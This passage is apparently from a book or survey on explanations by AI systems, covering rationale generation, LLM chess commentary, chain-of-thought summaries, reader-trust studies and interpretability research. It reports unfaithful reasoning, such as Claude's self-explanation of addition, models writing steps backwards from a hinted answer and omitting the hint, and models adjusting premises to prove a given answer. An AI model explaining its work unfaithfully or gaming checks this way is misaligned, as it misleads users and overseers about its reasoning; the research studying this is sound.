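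3. They described each move as a triple (*s*₁, *a*, *s*₂), which gives the state of the game before the move, the move, and the state afterwards, and used the grammar to attach a remark to it.
4. They trained a network of the kind used for machine translation to turn the triple into the remark.

The triple contains the frog's position and the layout of the map, but nothing about why the program preferred one move to another, such as the scores it gave to the alternatives. On three maps, the network's remarks matched the right rule of the grammar 78%, 69% and 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. These figures show that the network usually produced what a player might have said in that situation, but they don't measure whether the remark had anything to do with the program's choice.

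Fifty-three people then watched videos of three robots making identical moves. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. People ranked the rationalizing robot first for satisfaction most often, and its lead over each of the others was statistically significant. One participant wrote that its remarks let them get into the robot's mind. The remarks came from a network with no access to the robot's reasons, so this is the false belief that Kühn and Birk worried about. No robot accurately explained its moves in plain English, so the ranking doesn't show that people would prefer a rationalization to an accurate explanation.

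*Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) varied the information given to the network to produce different styles of rationale. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) described the goal of the first phase as an existence proof that generating rationales was technically feasible, which seems fair.

### What reaches the writer

Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, have since replaced purpose-built networks like this one. Developers use them to write explanations in three main ways, which differ in how much evidence of the original reasoning the model receives. The names in this table are specific to this section.

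| Design | What the writer receives | What a checker could compare the explanation with |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrator:** a language model puts another system's output into words | The other system's answer, perhaps with its rules, scores or search results | The other system's records and the facts of the case |
| **Summariser:** a second model shortens the steps that a reasoning model wrote before answering | The written steps | The full written steps, if the checker has access to them |
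| **Self-explanation:** a model accounts for its own answer | Its own earlier text and whatever internal information it can put into words | Experiments on the model |

### Following one chess move

Chess suits a separate explainer because the best engines play better than any human but output only a move and a score. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) combined an engine with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to comment on moves. They also gave the language model concepts that players use, such as king safety.

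An older engine, Stockfish 8, can score positions for these concepts. For each concept, Kim and colleagues took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring of 200,000 positions. They fed both groups to a neural chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, and recorded the numbers in one of its late layers. A simple classifier then found the direction *v* that best separated the two groups. If *h* stands for Leela's numbers before a move and *h*′ for those after it, the move changes the concept by

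*v* · *h*′ − *v* · *h*.

The language model receives the concepts that change most, the engine's evaluation, and a list of every attack on an opponent's piece. The list is meant to stop the model from mentioning illegal moves or pieces that aren't on the board.

In one of their examples, Black moves the queen to the square d3. The three selected concepts are pawns, Black's passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) and the safety of White's king. The comments compare as follows:

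| Writer | Main point of the comment | False statement marked by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A player on an online forum | Exchanging a rook will give more chances to attack the king. | None |
| GPT-4o alone | The move is solid and avoids exchanges. | That it avoids exchanges |
| GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation | The queen attacks a rook and threatens to take it with check. | That it threatens to take the rook |
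| GPT-4o with the evaluation, concepts and attack list | The move supports the advance of a passed pawn and keeps White under pressure. | None |

The last comment makes a sound argument for the move, but a different one from the human commentator's, and it omits the exchange that the commentator thought important. It also can't explain how the engine chose the move, because the moves came from games that people had played on the forum. Like RIETO, the system can justify an answer from any source. It uses Leela's internal numbers to find out what a move changes, not why anyone would choose it.

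Five strong players rated comments on 50 moves. The errors they found were of these kinds, and a comment could contain several:

| | GPT-4o alone | With the engine's evaluation | With concepts and attack list too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, from 0 to 1 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Illegal move or non-existent piece | 46% | 28% | 20% |
| Misunderstood tactics | 46% | 40% | 26% |
| Misunderstood long-term advantage | 28% | 26% | 28% |
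| Wrong verdict on the move or position | 32% | 30% | 34% |

Comments by human players scored 0.62 for correctness. The extra information made simple errors much rarer but left more complex ones about as common. Even with a complete list of attacks, a fifth of the comments mentioned an illegal move or a piece that didn't exist. The concepts and the list were provided together, so their separate effects can't be determined from these figures.

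### Error rates in 2026

Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, ran a larger test with newer language models. The models explained 325 moves, with and without tools to look up pieces, check legality and consult Stockfish. Another copy of GPT-5.4, with the same kind of tools, then split each commentary into claims and the claims into parts, and checked every part it could. In the paper's example, a commentary states that a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The queen is in the centre, but it doesn't attack b4, and a pawn blocks the e-file.

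| Model | Parts that were wrong, without tools | Parts that were wrong, with tools | Claims correct in every part, with tools | Experts' main points covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 59.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 74.1% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 57.1% | 57.2% |

Although the error rate was only 9.2%, about 41% of whole claims contained an error. The true rates are probably higher, because human players agreed with the checker at least 83% of the time when it rejected a claim but at most 57% of the time when it accepted one. Developers have already released newer models, so the exact percentages will become outdated.

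GPT-5.4 covered 44.6% of the experts' points without tools and 44.0% with them, so the tools did little to improve its choice of what to mention. A writer given more facts still has to work out which ones matter to a reader, the job Barzilay and colleagues wanted a communication engineer to do.

The kind of evidence the language model receives also matters. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well language models explain the behaviour of a program that chooses actions. Giving them the decision path, the series of tests leading to an action, sharply reduced invented statements. Giving them only the state sometimes produced more invented statements than giving them no description of the program's behaviour, apparently because models without a description made fewer assumptions.

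### Would a narrator defend a mistake?

Some of the moves in the test by Hebbar and colleagues were bad, and a good commentary should criticise them. The test can therefore be used to estimate *q*, which in the earlier RIETO calculation was the share of bad plans that the explainer supported.

They report an F1 score, which combines how many bad moves a model catches with how many good ones it wrongly criticises. If *c* is the number of bad moves caught, *f* the number of moves criticised and *b* the number of bad moves, then

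F1 = 2*c* / (*f* + *b*).

There were 41 clearly bad moves. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves with an F1 of 0.125, so *c*, the number of bad moves it criticised, must be 5. It did not criticise the other 36, so *q* was about 88%. With tools, it criticised 43 moves with an F1 of 0.976, so it criticised all 41 bad moves and *q* was zero.

Few safeguards in the history of these systems have had so large an effect. But as Hebbar and colleagues point out, the result shows only that the model can pass on the engine's verdict, not that it can judge chess. The same engine supplied both the evidence and the correct answers. This hardly matters in chess, because Stockfish is so strong. At the dam, if the narrator and the test both relied on the version of D5 that lacks its third condition, the test would miss the false alarm.

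An automatic grader may miss such errors too. Kim and colleagues had also built one, a language model that scores commentary with the help of an engine's evaluation. Hebbar and colleagues ran it on 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable parts were wrong, and it gave almost 40% of them a high score for relevance.

### Summaries of written reasoning

Since about 2024, developers have trained language models to write out long chains of steps before answering. These steps, called a chain of thought, resemble the execution trace of an expert system. The chain is far too long for most readers, and some developers don't publish it.

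Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the reasoning text that customers can read as a summary written by a different model. The model that did the reasoning never receives this summary, and no setting returns the original steps. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, hide the summary unless the customer requests it. In 2025, according to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models had moved to summaries.

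Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to keep its benefits while preventing misuse. It also says that summarisation "preserves the key ideas", but gives no figure to support this. Outsiders can't easily check, because they would need the original steps to see what the summary left out. They can estimate how much was cut, because customers pay for the full reasoning and can see its length on the bill.

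Whether an omission matters depends on the reader. Suppose a reasoning model assesses the dam and writes, among several pages of steps, that it was given no reservoir reading and will assume the level is steady. A summary could include the key idea, that weak drain flow points to clogged drains, but leave out the assumption. The owner would then learn no more about the reservoir than from the rebuilt argument, which also omitted it.

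A summary can misreport a model's written steps, or report them accurately when the steps themselves misdescribe how the model reached its answer. When a model publishes its steps, as DeepSeek R1 does, researchers could measure the first kind of error by deleting or altering an important step and checking whether the summary changes. Measuring the second kind requires experiments on the reasoning model.

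### What readers do with each kind of explanation

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on people who couldn't easily check the answers. The participants had finished high school, and the questions came from a difficult Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. Each person saw eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

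Of five groups of 25, one saw only the answer, one saw R1's written steps, and one saw another model's summary of those steps. The other two saw arguments that a third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards, with one group seeing only arguments for the answer and the other seeing arguments for and against it.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Found it helpful for seeing how the AI reached its answer |
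|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Written steps | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the steps | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The argument for the answer resembles a REX explanation. Readers found this argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although the model that wrote the argument had played no part in reaching the answer. They found the actual written steps the least helpful.

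Palod and colleagues conclude that written steps and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Readers of the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, and readers of the written steps made as many correct judgements as readers of the two-sided explanation. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points between two groups could easily be chance. The two-sided explanation had the best result on wrong answers and deserves a larger trial.

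When readers found the written steps helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they found the steps unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged correctly 67% of the time. Confusing steps seem to have served as a warning. A summariser that turns every chain of reasoning into equally clear prose could remove this warning, though the study didn't test that directly.

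### An addition and its explanation

When a person asks a language model to explain its answer, the same network produces both the answer and the explanation. This doesn't guarantee that the explanation is accurate.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimates the sum while another works out the last digit exactly. An estimate in the low to middle nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report the full study in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

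When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. This justification is correct and anyone can check it, but it isn't what the network did. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. If so, the explanation arose in much the same way as the *Frogger* remarks, by imitating what a person would say.

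Like RIETO's explanations, the schoolbook method could mislead someone trying to predict the system's later mistakes, because a network that estimates might get different sums wrong than a pupil who forgets to carry.

When given a cosine too hard for it to calculate and a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, writing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, researchers found signs inside the network that Claude had carried out the step it wrote down. The same model can therefore explain one answer faithfully and invent an explanation for another, and readers may not be able to tell which it has done from the text alone.

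These findings come from one fairly small model that newer ones have replaced. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools. Finding no trace of a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

### Testing whether an explanation mentions a hint

Because the mechanisms a model actually used are hard to observe, researchers can also test its self-explanations by looking for inconsistencies in its outputs, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes. For example, a model may argue for the same answer to each of two contradictory questions, or change its answer because of a hint in the question.

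In an invented version of the hint test for the dam, a researcher gives a language model 100 inspection reports, and it diagnoses high uplift in 20. She then adds the sentence "The chief inspector suspects high uplift" to each report and runs the model again, and it diagnoses high uplift in 70. The hint probably caused most of the 50 changes, so she reads the explanations for those cases. If only 15 mention the chief inspector, the other 35 omit something that apparently determined the answer, although they may still contain sound statements about drains.

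This test is useful because the researcher knows one of the causes, the hint she added. It doesn't show whether the rest of the explanation is faithful. Some answers might also have changed without the hint, so she should rerun the original reports to see how often that happens.

Yanda Chen and colleagues studied hints of this kind for Anthropic in 2025, and the title of their paper states the finding: *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews related work, including an experiment in which three other reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without long reasoning. That experiment used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* likewise found that models trained to write long reasoning were generally more faithful, though not entirely so.

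*Lie to Me* describes another test, which alters the written steps. Researchers cut the reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake, then let the model finish. If a serious mistake in the middle never changes the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The same test would be useful for the dam explanation. If a researcher changed "the drains have clogged" to "the drains are clear" and the model still concluded that uplift was high, its conclusion probably didn't depend on the sentence about clogged drains.

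### Reading reasons from inside the model

If a model's account of its reasons is unreliable, one alternative is to read them directly from its internal numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presented the Jacobian lens, a method for doing part of this.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, *h*, for every word or piece of a word. The lens measures how small changes to *h* at a given layer would affect what the model writes later. For layer ℓ, it averages this effect over many positions and 1,000 sample texts:

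*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ℓ.

Multiplying the current numbers by *J*ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step for choosing words produces a ranked list of words the model is disposed to use, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. In other cases, the list showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading.

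Such a list could show the reader of an explanation something the model didn't write. If "inspector" ranked high while the model diagnosed the dam, but its explanation was only about drains, the reader would have a reason to ask about the hint.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the concepts a model can report and use for deliberate reasoning are a small part of what it represents. The model can't report the much larger volume of processing beneath them. When the researchers suppressed the reportable part, the model could still write fluently and draw many inferences automatically, but it struggled with complex reasoning. An explanation read from the reportable part would therefore miss whatever the automatic processing contributed. The two pathways for addition may be part of that automatic processing, which would help explain why Claude's account of them was wrong, but this is a guess,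 and the two studies used different models.

In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single piece of the model's vocabulary, so it might show "drain" but not "the reservoir level has not dropped". Its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. It also produces words rather than an argument, so a person or another language model has to connect "drain", "pressure" and "inspector", and the resulting argument could be another reconstruction.

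An experiment can test whether a concept affects the answer. In the 2025 research, researchers asked Claude to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas and replaced it with one of California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This result gives a reader much stronger reason to trust the explanation "because Dallas is in Texas" than seeing "Texas" on a list does.

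### Supplied facts, labelled additions and permission to refuse

The Security Assistant's text planner could express only what its content graph contained, but a language model given a similar graph can add content that is not in it. The chess results suggest that supplying checked facts considerably reduces how much the model makes up but does not eliminate the problem, so someone also has to check the finished text.

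A language model's background knowledge about dams could hide a fault in the dam rules. Suppose the model receives a trace from the version of D5 without its third condition. It might write that the drains have clogged "because their flow has dropped while the reservoir has stayed level", even though the solver never checked the reservoir.

Labels would help here. A checking program could compare each sentence with the trace and with an approved list of background facts, such as the causal links L1 to L7:

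| Sentence in the draft | What the check finds | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| The flow from the drains has dropped. | The user's answer to question 5 | The sentence, marked as a finding |
| The program concluded from this that the drains have clogged. | The damaged rule D5 | The sentence, marked as the program's reasoning |
| Clogged drains leave more water under the dam, which raises the pressure. | Background link L4; the program didn't use it | The sentence, marked as added background |
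| The reservoir level has not dropped. | No source | Nothing, or a warning that nobody has checked this |

The labels separate the explanation of the program from the justification of its verdict, and the last row turns an invented fact into a useful question. The check would work best on simple statements of fact. Hebbar and colleagues found that even a checker with reliable tools can choose the wrong tool or misread the result. Only a trial with owners could show whether they would pay attention to the labels.

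RIETO could also report that it had no justification for a value. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that translate a problem into formal logic and prove an answer. In one version of the test, the model receives the answer and must either prove it or report failure. In another, the model writes the premises first. The researchers lock them before asking for the proof and flag any attempt to change them. They also check whether the model can prove both "true" and "false" for the same problem. A valid proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so a model that can prove both has probably adjusted the premises to suit the answer.

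Telling a model that it may refuse is less dependable. Anthropic's 2025 research found that Claude declines by default to answer questions about unfamiliar people, and that familiarity switches this default off. This sometimes happens when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then makes something up. A model trained on a lot of text about dams might similarly produce an argument for high uplift at a dam about which it has almost no data.

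The owner's engineer could run the two-sided check herself. She would give the model the same findings twice, once with the verdict "high uplift" and once with "normal uplift", and ask it each time to justify the verdict or report that it cannot. If it produces a confident argument both times, neither argument is a reason to lower the reservoir.
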